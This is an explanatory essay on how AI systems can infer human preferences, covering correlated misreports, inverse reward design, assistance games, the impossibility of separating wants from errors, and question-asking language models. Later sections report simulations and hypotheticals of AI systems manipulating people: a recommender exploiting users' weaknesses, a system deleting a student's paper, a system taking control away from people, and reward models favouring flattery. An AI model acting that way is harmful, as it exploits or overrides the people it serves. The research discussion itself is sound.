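The same reasoning applies to what people say in conversation. Suppose a software assistant plans Ana's working week. She wants either more output or more free time, and the assistant starts with even odds. When asked, she says "output" with probability 0.9 if she wants output, but also with probability 0.4 if she wants free time, perhaps because ambition sounds better.

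She says "output". The assistant's belief that she wants output becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

Then she has a choice between extra work and a free evening, and takes the free evening. Someone who wants output would do this with probability 0.2, and someone who wants free time with probability 0.8. The belief falls to:

(0.69 × 0.2) / (0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.8) = 0.36

So the assistant now estimates that she probably wants free time, although her statement still raises the probability that she wants what she said. If it had ignored her statement, that probability would have fallen from 50% to 20%.

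Suppose Ana had said "output" on five days in a row before taking the evening off. An assistant that treats the five answers as independent multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4 each time, reaching about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. The free evening then lowers this only to 94%, so the assistant would keep filling her evenings with work.

But the answers may all have the same cause. If Ana's manager can read her messages to the assistant, she has the same reason to say "output" on Friday as on Monday. Suppose that whatever makes her misreport lasts all week, so that she gives the same answer every time. The probability of hearing "output" five times is then 0.9 if she wants output and 0.4 if she doesn't, the same as for one answer, so the four repeats add no evidence about what she wants.

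| What the assistant has heard | Belief in "output" | After the free evening |
|---|---|---|
| "Output" once | 69% | 36% |
| "Output" five times, treated as independent | 98% | 94% |
| "Output" five times, one shared cause of error | 69% | 36% |

Most real cases probably fall in between. Asking Ana five times helps if she sometimes misreads the question, since she is unlikely to misread it every time, but it doesn't help if she is answering out of fear of her manager. The assistant therefore needs to know why people misreport, as well as how often. Evidence that the same cause would not distort also helps, such as an answer her manager can't read. Even the free evening is weaker evidence than it looks if the manager had told everyone to go home.

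Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their model implicitly treats a designer's errors as independent, and that they hoped to account for systematic errors in later work. If five engineers all write goals for the same lava-free field, their agreement is no evidence of what they would want done about lava.

### Switches, carpets and other signals

Words and written goals are only two of the things a robot can learn from. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one formula for many of them. The listener has to work out which options the person was choosing between, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. Then:

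P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person did, C is the set of options, and r is the reward function the robot is learning. The function ψ, called the *grounding*, turns an option into robot behaviour, so r(ψ(c)) is the reward of that behaviour. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. As before, β is how reliably the person picks the best option. If Ana wants free time, and β times the difference in reward between the two evenings is about 1.39, the formula gives an 80% chance that she picks the free one.

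The formula is most useful when the options are not obvious. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so they seem to prefer that it stand still rather than finish what it was doing. The robot should therefore learn to avoid whatever it was about to do. A spotless carpet next to a well-worn path suggests that people have been careful not to walk on the carpet. When somebody tells a robot "Do not go into the water", it could comply by never moving again, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Inverse reward design is also a special case of the formula, in which the options are the goals the designer might have written.

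But a listener can easily be wrong about which options a person had. If no extra work was available on the evening Ana went home, she did not choose free time over work, and her going home is no evidence of what she wants.

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities, and they give each kind of signal its own β, much as economists give survey answers and real purchases separate noise scales. This is valid only if the signals are independent once we know what the person wants. They point out that this assumption fails when people can choose how to give feedback. For example, what we can infer from someone switching a robot off depends on whether that was the only control or they could also have nudged it onto a better path. In their simulations, a robot learned more when it considered the kind of feedback the person had not used, but it did badly if it assumed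 that people chose their kind of feedback carefully when they actually chose at random.

### Instructions and descriptions

Ana could tell her assistant "keep Thursday evening free" or "I care more about my evenings than about finishing early". The instruction is clearer about Thursday, but the description is more useful for other days. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied when people use instructions or descriptions, and how a listener could infer the speaker's values from either.

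In their experiment, people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's colour and pattern determined its value. For each tourist, the guide saw one patch of mushrooms and learned whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches that the guide could not see. The guide then used menus to choose either an instruction, such as picking the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as the value of spots. The researchers excluded people who failed checks, which left 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 guides.

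Guides preferred to give instructions when the tourist was visiting only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit other patches too. This makes sense given earlier simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), which showed that instructions work best when the speaker knows the situation and descriptions work best across many situations.

An instruction suggests the speaker was thinking about the present choice, so the listener should not generalise much from it. A description suggests the speaker was thinking further ahead. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that inferred both the speaker's values and how far ahead the speaker was thinking. From one piece of advice, it averaged 0.94 points per choice in new patches, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the advice literally. It did very slightly better than a listener that knew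 how many patches each tourist would visit, because guides did not adapt their advice exactly as the model predicted. A listener that assumed the same number of future patches for everyone did less well.

The experiment also found that guides regularly told the truth even when they could have helped tourists more by exaggerating, for instance by saying that spots were worth 2 points when they were worth 1. But it covers only part of Ana's problem, because the guides knew what the mushrooms were worth and had nothing to gain by hiding it. It tests whether a listener can infer values from brief wording, but not whether the listener can correct a speaker who is mistaken about their own values.

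### When another question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve what the listener does next by more than the question costs. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this idea through decades of research on interactive systems. One way to write it is:

value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − expected value of acting now

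Suppose that a week planned around what Ana really wants is worth 10 points and any other week is worth nothing. After the free evening, the assistant thinks there is a 64% chance that she wants free time, so it would plan for that and expect 6.4 points. It could first show her two sample weeks, one busy and one light, and ask which she prefers. Suppose she picks the one that matches what she wants 80% of the time, and her errors here are independent of her earlier ones. If she picks the busy week, the belief in "output" rises from 36% to 69%, and the assistant should change its plan. If she picks the light week, it should keep its plan. It follows her choice either way, so it expects 8 points. Asking therefore adds 1.6 points on average, and the assistant should ask if the interruption lowers the value of her week by less than that.

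Asking "output or free time?" again would add no information if the same cause would distort the answer. Counting repeats as independent makes the assistant overconfident and also removes its reason to check. If it had wrongly reached 98% after five repeats, it would see no point in showing her the two weeks, because even if she picked the light one, its belief would fall only to 94% and it would still plan for output.

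Jeon and colleagues suggest choosing the kind of feedback expected to reveal the most information, and they note that the method can easily account for the time it takes people to give it. In their simulations, the best approach was to ask for demonstrations at first, when the robot had little information, and for comparisons later, to settle the details. But an informative answer isn't always useful. An answer that lowers confidence in a belief from 98% to 94% has no value if the plan stays the same.

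Researchers are trying to build this trade-off into language models. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a single model to ask more or fewer questions according to penalties stated in its prompt. *Learning to Clarify* trains assistants to work within the amount of effort users choose to put in, using tasks with some of the information hidden.

All of this depends on the assistant knowing how uncertain it is, and recent tests suggest that language models often don't. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models that can process images to ask for clarification when they were unsure which object a speaker meant. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise that they were uncertain or to ask a suitable question. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI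 Collaboration* (2026) found that models asked more questions when their stated beliefs were more spread out, and that their questions usually named the piece causing the confusion. But the spread was a poor predictor of the models' mistakes. An assistant that used it to decide when to ask would miss many cases where a question would help and interrupt in others where it wouldn't.

### People who teach and people who don't

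Every calculation so far has relied on a model of the human, and that model may be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied one way this can happen. A *literal* person does what they want, while a *teaching* person ("pedagogic" in the paper) acts to show the robot what they want. A robot is also called literal or teaching, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

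Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and starts with even odds. If the grass is off limits, everyone walks on the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on grass or pavement equally often, but a person who is teaching the robot always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that there is a 67% chance the grass is off limits, and if it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain. If the person was only walking home, that certainty is unjustified, and seeing more people walk on the pavement won't correct it.

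The opposite mistake is less serious. When a teaching person takes the pavement, a literal robot is less confident than it could be, but its belief has moved in the right direction. Milli and Dragan proved that something similar holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the pairs rank as follows:

1. Teaching person, teaching robot
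2. Teaching person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, teaching robot

The proof starts from the definition of each robot as the best possible partner for the kind of person it assumes. A teaching robot therefore does at least as well as a literal robot when paired with a teaching person, and no better when paired with a literal person. The middle step is that the literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a literal one, because the teaching person adapts to it.

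They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some people were only trying to score. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. As expected from the proof, the robot did worse when it mistook the first group for teachers than when it took the teachers' actions literally. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the one that assumed teaching, although this difference was not statistically significant.

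One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the teaching robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. The real people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody identified.

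Sumers and colleagues got a more encouraging result, since their listener did better by reading more into the advice than its literal meaning. Their guides all chose from a short menu with the stated aim of helping, so the model had fewer ways to be wrong. In ordinary conversation, a listener has much less reason to assume every word was carefully chosen.

Switching to a human model that predicts people's behavior more accurately may not solve the problem, because Milli and Dragan show that such a model can be worse for working out what people want. Their proof uses nine observations, which we can retell as remarks by people like Ana. Of the three people who want output, two say "promote me" and one says "I'm fine". Of the six who want free time, four say "fewer hours" and two say "I'm fine".

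Model A has all these frequencies right. Model B differs only in swapping the numbers for people who want free time, so that two-thirds of them say "I'm fine". Model A is therefore better at predicting remarks. But suppose a listener starts with even odds and hears "I'm fine". Using Model A, the listener would put the chance that the speaker wants free time at 50%, compared with 67% using Model B. Model B leads to better guesses, because two of the three people who said "I'm fine" do want free time.

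Model B is more accurate here only because its error cancels the error in the listener's even starting odds. Twice as many people in the group want free time as want output, so the odds should have started at two to one in favor of free time. With those odds, Model A also gives 67%, while Model B gives 80%, which is too high. A designer therefore can't judge a human model separately from the prior used with it. The next section takes up the harder question of whether a system could learn both from the evidence.

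### Assistance games

Inverse reward design handles one statement, made before the robot starts work, while an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, covers the whole interaction. A person and an assistant act in turn or together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant earns more reward by learning what the person wants, so asking, watching and waiting can all help. The framework dates from 2014 and 2016, but for years researchers solved only tiny examples, typically with ten or fewer possible goals.

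*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong. In the paper's own algorithm, part of a neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

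Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of human behavior. Those that assumed people build almost optimally finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated recorded players finished about 9%, and models that combined imitation with planning finished 26%. The combined models were slightly worse than pure imitation at predicting a player's next move, but they seemed to produce the best assistants. This fits Milli and Dragan's warning about judging a human model by its predictions alone.

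Real players then built a house alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

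This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a detailed goal from what someone does. But the players had a complete house in mind because the experiment gave them one, so we can't learn much from the results about helping someone who wants a house but hasn't decided what it should look like.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an assistant can guarantee over many rounds, even if the person's preference changes between rounds. They give efficient methods whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

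Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee depends on some strong assumptions. The person must also follow a particular algorithm, and the assistant must see how much reward each round produced. The sequence of preferences must be fixed in advance, so they can't change in response to what the assistant does, which rules out constructed preferences. If Ana starts to enjoy free evenings only after the assistant has given her a few, the guarantee no longer applies.

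*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language models. It treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's goal is a sentence in ordinary language and the assistant can ask a question or act. To make its tests more realistic, the paper gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the program that plays the user. This is sensible given Milli and Dragan's results, although both the user and the model of the user are still software.

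Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers might train a chat assistant in this way. One language model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the user, because the judge would score the result against the task rather than the user's satisfaction. But the judge would rely on a written description of the task, which is itself a stated goal and may also leave out things its writer didn't think of, such as lava.

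## Why evidence alone cannot separate a misreport from an unusual wish

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a system cannot work out both what someone wants and what mistakes they make without further assumptions, however long it watches them. So if a listener needs a human model to interpret what people say, it cannot learn that model from the same evidence as their wants unless it makes such assumptions. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which means whether any amount of the available evidence could single out one answer.

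### A poker player and a bowl of porridge

In one of their examples, a woman playing poker holds a full house, and her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. That is very unlikely from the cards alone, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judged from his confidence that he had the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, and each explains the call.

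Armstrong and Mindermann split any explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. The *reward* is what the person wants, written as a score for each action in each situation. The *planner* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R fit the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

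To give the observer every advantage, they assume that it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, several explanations fit. Suppose a man eats porridge every morning although there is also toast on the table:

| Planner | Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| He takes what he wants most | Porridge 1, toast 0 | Eats porridge |
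| He takes what he wants least | Porridge −1, toast 0 | Eats porridge |
| He eats porridge whatever he wants | Porridge 0, toast 0 | Eats porridge |

The same construction works for a whole life. If the observer gives one point to whatever the person would do in each situation and no points to anything else, the person counts as perfectly rational. If the observer reverses both the points and the planner, the same person counts as someone who always errs. Any wants can fit any behaviour, because the observer can pair them with a planner that ignores them.

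A system that guesses wrong could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which implies that whatever the system does, its conduct is at least half as bad, under some possible reward, as the worst mistake it could make. Since every reward fits the evidence, the evidence can't rule that one out.

An observer who sees a man eat porridge every day needs prior beliefs about people to rule out that he hates it. The idea sounds absurd, but nothing the observer saw contradicts it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

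### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

Scientists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that this principle does not rule out the absurd explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward.

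Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour must together produce it. A program that specifies the pair therefore needs only a small addition to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.

The absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, because a program that already encodes the person's behaviour needs only a line or two more to specify that he wants nothing, or that he wants to do whatever he does.

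A sensible pair probably needs much more information, because it has to record which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to quantify such differences for each person. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People shown a well-known puzzle about gambles disagree over which answers are rational, and sometimes one person's own judgments conflict.

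Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but state it as a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible pair is very short. Simplicity has another problem that doesn't depend on the conjecture. If you put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair, the new pair predicts the same behaviour. In any reasonable language, the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. So even if the sensible account were very simple, simplicity would hardly favour it over its opposite.

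Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three explanations of the porridge, but an observer could still explain half of the man's life with one of them and the rest with another.

### Ruth says she doesn't want a party

The result covers speech too, since speaking is something people do. The planner then turns wants into words. Suppose that Ruth is about to retire and her colleagues ask whether she would like a party. In the simplest version, she either says what she wants or says the opposite:

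| | She says what she wants | She says the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **She wants a party** | "Yes, please" | "No party" |
| **She wants no party** | "No party" | "Yes, please" |

Ruth says "No party", which leaves two possibilities. Either she doesn't want a party, which is slightly unusual, or she wants one and misreports. She was certain to give this answer in both cases, so it doesn't favour either one.

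They might ask Ruth, "Did you mean that?" She will say yes if she really wants no party. She will also say yes if she wants one but says the opposite of the truth, because the true answer is no. Asking ten times would produce the same answer each time.

An indirect question can identify someone who *always* says the opposite of the truth. Her colleagues could ask, "If we had asked whether you wanted a party, would you have said yes?" The accurate Ruth answers no. The misreporting Ruth would also have said no, but she has to give the opposite of the true answer here too, so she says yes. This trick comes from logic puzzles about liars, where it works because the solver knows exactly how the liar lies. If Ruth misreports only her wish for a party, perhaps out of modesty, she will truthfully answer that she would have said no, and her colleagues still can't tell her from the accurate Ruth.

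A follow-up question therefore helps only if they assume something about why Ruth might misreport what she wants. Suppose they assume that half of the people who refuse a party out of modesty would admit it to a close friend in private. A second refusal, given to the friend, is then evidence that she doesn't want a party, because people who don't want one would refuse again twice as often as people who are being modest. But they can't check the figure of one half from Ruth's answers. They could look at how other colleagues reacted after refusing a party and getting one anyway, but most of them probably smiled and thanked everybody, which polite people do whether or not they wanted the party.

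Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about people who misperceive how their choices turn out. An observer sees which options someone picks, but not how well they turn out. Suppose a restaurant serves Ruth a good meal 40% of the time, and she remembers half of the bad meals as good. The restaurant then seems good to her 70% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If she misremembers every other restaurant in the same way, she chooses exactly as an unbiased diner would in a town with better restaurants. However long the observer records where she eats, he cannot tell whether she is the biased diner or the unbiased one.

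Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making a choice fail several times in a row. An unbiased diner would give up on the restaurant. A diner with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news more heavily the more confident she is, would keep going back. They show that a finite run of failures can separate the two as reliably as the observer likes, if the diner is already confident enough. But the test can fail when the bias does not depend on the diner's beliefs. For example, a diner who overlooks some good meals but notices every bad one reacts to a run of bad meals just as an unbiased diner would.

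This is fairly encouraging about follow-up questions, because a challenge can sometimes reveal what watching can't. But in this case the challenge involves serving someone several bad dinners, and the listener still has to know how it would affect the error.

Her colleagues could instead assume that Ruth wants what most people want. They would often be right, but not about people with unusual wishes. If everyone reads "no party" as modesty, someone who really doesn't want one has no way to say so.

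### Assuming that people are nearly rational

People interpret each other successfully every day and often agree about who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Most of these seem too obvious to mention. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. A designer can avoid the impossibility result by building in such assumptions, but the system's conclusions then depend on them.

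The most common assumption in value learning is that people usually choose what is best for them and that their errors are random. This rules out a man who always does what he wants least, but it fails when errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. A system that assumes random errors can't distinguish her from a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

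Assuming the wrong specific bias can be just as bad. If the system attributes the student's late nights to overvaluing immediate rewards, it may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues point out that it might then delete her paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

For speech, the equivalent assumption is that people mostly say what they want, apart from slips. If Ruth really has the unusual wish, this assumption would serve her well. But it would also mean accepting every answer that people give out of politeness or fear, and those errors tend to go in one direction.

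### Learning the errors from known goals

A more flexible approach is to list some likely errors and infer them together with the wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that does this, testing for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation. It models temptation by multiplying the value of something *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where a larger *k* means more impatience. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. They will therefore plan to wait for the $110, then change their mind once they can have the $100 immediately.

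In the paper's main example, someone chooses between a vegetarian cafe and a donut shop three times. They end up at the donut shop twice, and the third time they take a long detour to the cafe, which makes sense if they are avoiding the temptation of the donuts on the direct route. The program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe. A program that doesn't account for temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as a random error.

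Evans and colleagues also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the imaginary diner preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of seven points, the true split could easily be even. Even close agreement would show only that the assumptions built into the program match people's own, since nobody could independently check what the diner preferred. The program can also find only the errors its designers thought of.

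When an observer knows what error a person is making, the error can make that person easier to understand. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone choosing a path near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from their choice which one they prefer. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward.

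Shah and colleagues tried to learn errors without listing them first. They simulated agents in small mazes with a few rewarding or harmful squares. Some agents were rational, and others were impatient, overconfident, too cautious or short-sighted, with or without random errors. A neural network tried to learn how each kind of agent planned and what it wanted, from 8,000 examples. All the methods assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes. To score each method, the researchers calculated how much reward someone would earn by pursuing the wants it had inferred:

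| What the method assumed or knew | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent always chooses the best action | 67% |
| The agent makes random errors | 80% |
| The agent is roughly rational, with errors to be learned | 86% |
| The agent's goals in 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | about 90% |
| None of these | 3% |

The method in the last row was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour. When the walls moved, it predicted 72% of a rational agent's actions, while none of the others predicted more than 64%. The planner and reward it found fitted what the agents did, but the reward was almost useless for working out what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, and a designer who tested only predictions would have chosen this method.

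Learning the agents' errors worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network's imprecision reduced its performance. For rational agents, the network recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact planner. When otherwise rational agents made random errors, the exact planner recovered 9%.

Known goals helped the most, but the experiment used only simulated agents, whose goals the researchers had chosen. With real people, someone has to decide which goals to treat as known. A researcher can pay participants for points in a game and assume that they want points. The researcher must also assume that people make the same errors in other tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. Someone could learn a lot about how Ruth plays a maze game without learning whether she is modest about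 parties.

### Trusting what people say on reflection

A listener could also assume that people's considered statements are closer to what they want than their behaviour is. Hoang (2020) suggests a version of this in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*. Someone might choose to watch a cat video but wish they preferred videos about mathematics. Hoang wants systems to serve the preference people wish they had, and proposes assuming that their answers to questions reflect it better than their behaviour does. He presents this as one possible approach in a largely speculative paper.

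The assumption works well for a smoker like the one Evans and colleagues describe, who smokes every day but wishes to quit, if he says so when asked. Behaviour can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which some people clicked on more links because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would have made their search harder.

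But a calm statement can still be wrong. Ruth may refuse the party calmly after thinking about how it would look to accept. Someone may say they want mathematics videos because it sounds better, in which case the cat videos they watch are better evidence of what they want. The students who wrote down their reasons before choosing a poster had reflected more than the others, but they were less satisfied with their choices. Asking for more reflection also raises the earlier objection again, that different ways of reflecting could produce different people.

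### Building on partial preferences

Armstrong has since proposed starting from what happens inside people's heads. In the poker example, an observer might be able to read the woman's thoughts. If she had calculated her chances from the cards and called because she expected to win, it would seem clear that she wanted the money. If she had studied Bob's manner and called because she expected to lose, it would seem clear that she wanted him to win. The impossibility result would no longer apply, because it concerns only behaviour and the observer could see which process led to the call.

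In his research agenda, he looks for *partial preferences*, the comparisons people make in their mental models while holding everything else constant. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. A system would elicit these with short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind, because a long conversation could produce constructed preferences. It would then group similar preferences, weight them by how strongly the person holds them, and add them up.

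People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. In Armstrong's scheme, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes would reduce the weight of his craving. If Ruth wants a party but also wishes she cared less about attention, the second wish would count against the party but not automatically cancel her wish for it. The scheme handles mistaken beliefs separately. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the system would count happiness and respect as the preferences, and steer them away from the relationship if it would bring neither.

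This proposal is more detailed than the others, and it allows for people whose preferences conflict. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption, since nothing in the brain requires it. The system must also work out which brain activity means "rich" or "party", and nobody knows how to do this reliably. Without access to the brain, it would have to rely on answers to the short questions, and Ruth could misreport those too.

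It is also hard to extend the comparisons to unfamiliar situations. One critic objected that he values good conscious experiences but can't tell which physical systems have them, so he doesn't know how anyone could turn this value into a preference about every possible future. The agenda also leaves open how to handle preferences that refer to themselves. Armstrong gave the agenda at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI.

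### Whether language models already understand people

Large language models may offer an easier answer, because they have learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe one another's wishes, excuses and mistakes. This text includes many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must share, so designers may no longer need to write them down.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method in which a language model estimates how likely each human judgement is to be biased, and the system then adjusts β, the person's assumed reliability, for that judgement. This improved what the system learned, even though the language model sometimes missed biases or flagged biases that weren't there.

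*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw people's preferences between currencies, which did not match what the currencies were worth. The paper attributes the models' biases partly to misreading people's preferences from their behaviour. It also reports that models continued to copy a behaviour when the text explicitly described it as a bias, so a model can apparently be told that something is a mistake and still treat it as an example to follow.

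Problems also appear in *reward models*, which developers train to score answers as people would. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of answers, such as wordiness. On average, these features had a correlation of 0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. The models had learned patterns in the training data that did not reflect what people wanted. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces other biases to the language models that developers turn into reward models. The Llama and Gemma families of language models had different biases before training on human preferences, and reward models built from them kept those differences.

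Language models probably make it much easier to give a system ordinary assumptions about people, but they don't apply those assumptions reliably. Although better models may well make fewer such errors, they would still be learning from what people wrote, and writing is also behaviour. If most writers think that anyone who refuses a party is being modest, a model that has learned perfectly from them will treat Ruth's refusal as modesty, and she will get a party even if she doesn't want one.

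### Knowing people's weaknesses

A system that did learn how people go wrong could use this knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that can match a user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that can exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that someone watches to the end is:

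P(watch) = e^(−(Δ_R² + Δ_p²))

Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on this user. The user gains 10 − 100 × Δ_R² points from watching, whatever the value of Δ_p. A gain of zero means the user would have done just as well spending the time on something else.

One invented video suits the user but has few effective tricks (Δ_R² = 0.05, Δ_p² = 0.6). Another is a worse match but has more effective tricks (Δ_R² = 0.15, Δ_p² = 0.1). The user has a 52% chance of finishing the first and would gain 5 points. They have a 78% chance of finishing the second and would lose 5 points. A system that recommends the video the user is most likely to finish will therefore choose the second.

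In the simulation, a system that had information about both the preferences and the weaknesses of its users got them to finish about 77% of videos but left them at about −2.4 points. A system that always chose what users would most enjoy got them to finish 46% and left them at about +3. Every other system that aimed for finished videos also harmed users. The one that started with information only about their preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it learned their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values.

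The exact figures mean little because they depend on how the researchers defined the users. The harm required a bad goal as well as the knowledge, but many real systems have goals like this one. Gorman and Armstrong also worry about systems still in development, which may learn people's weaknesses before designers have finished correcting their goals.

Even a system with a good goal might have reason to interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if people pursue their own wants imperfectly, a system that served those wants as well as possible would take control away from them. Their model has no term for self-determination, so it includes no penalty for this loss of control.

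Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend that systems learn values directly, instead of learning people's biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. This is hard because a system with no information about how Ruth might misreport can only treat her reports as accurate. They expect designers to supply the missing assumptions a few at a time, checking what the system does after each addition, and they think a complete list would be too long to write by hand.

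## Language models that question their users

A language model has learned many ordinary assumptions about people and can ask about what those assumptions leave open. For example, someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve, and one question would usually settle which. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named this approach *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). The model writes its own questions ("generative") and chooses each one based on the answers so far ("active").

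### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people for three tasks in which a model had to predict a person's preferences or judgments. One task was about which online articles the person would want to read, another about when they would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and the third about which email addresses they thought software should accept as valid. People disagree about all of these, so the model could not have learned the answers in advance.

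GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes in one of three styles. It asked open-ended questions, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why; asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked reading about health; or made up an example, such as an article or an email address, and asked for their reaction. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted. For the articles task, some labelled existing articles instead.

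Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when they said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

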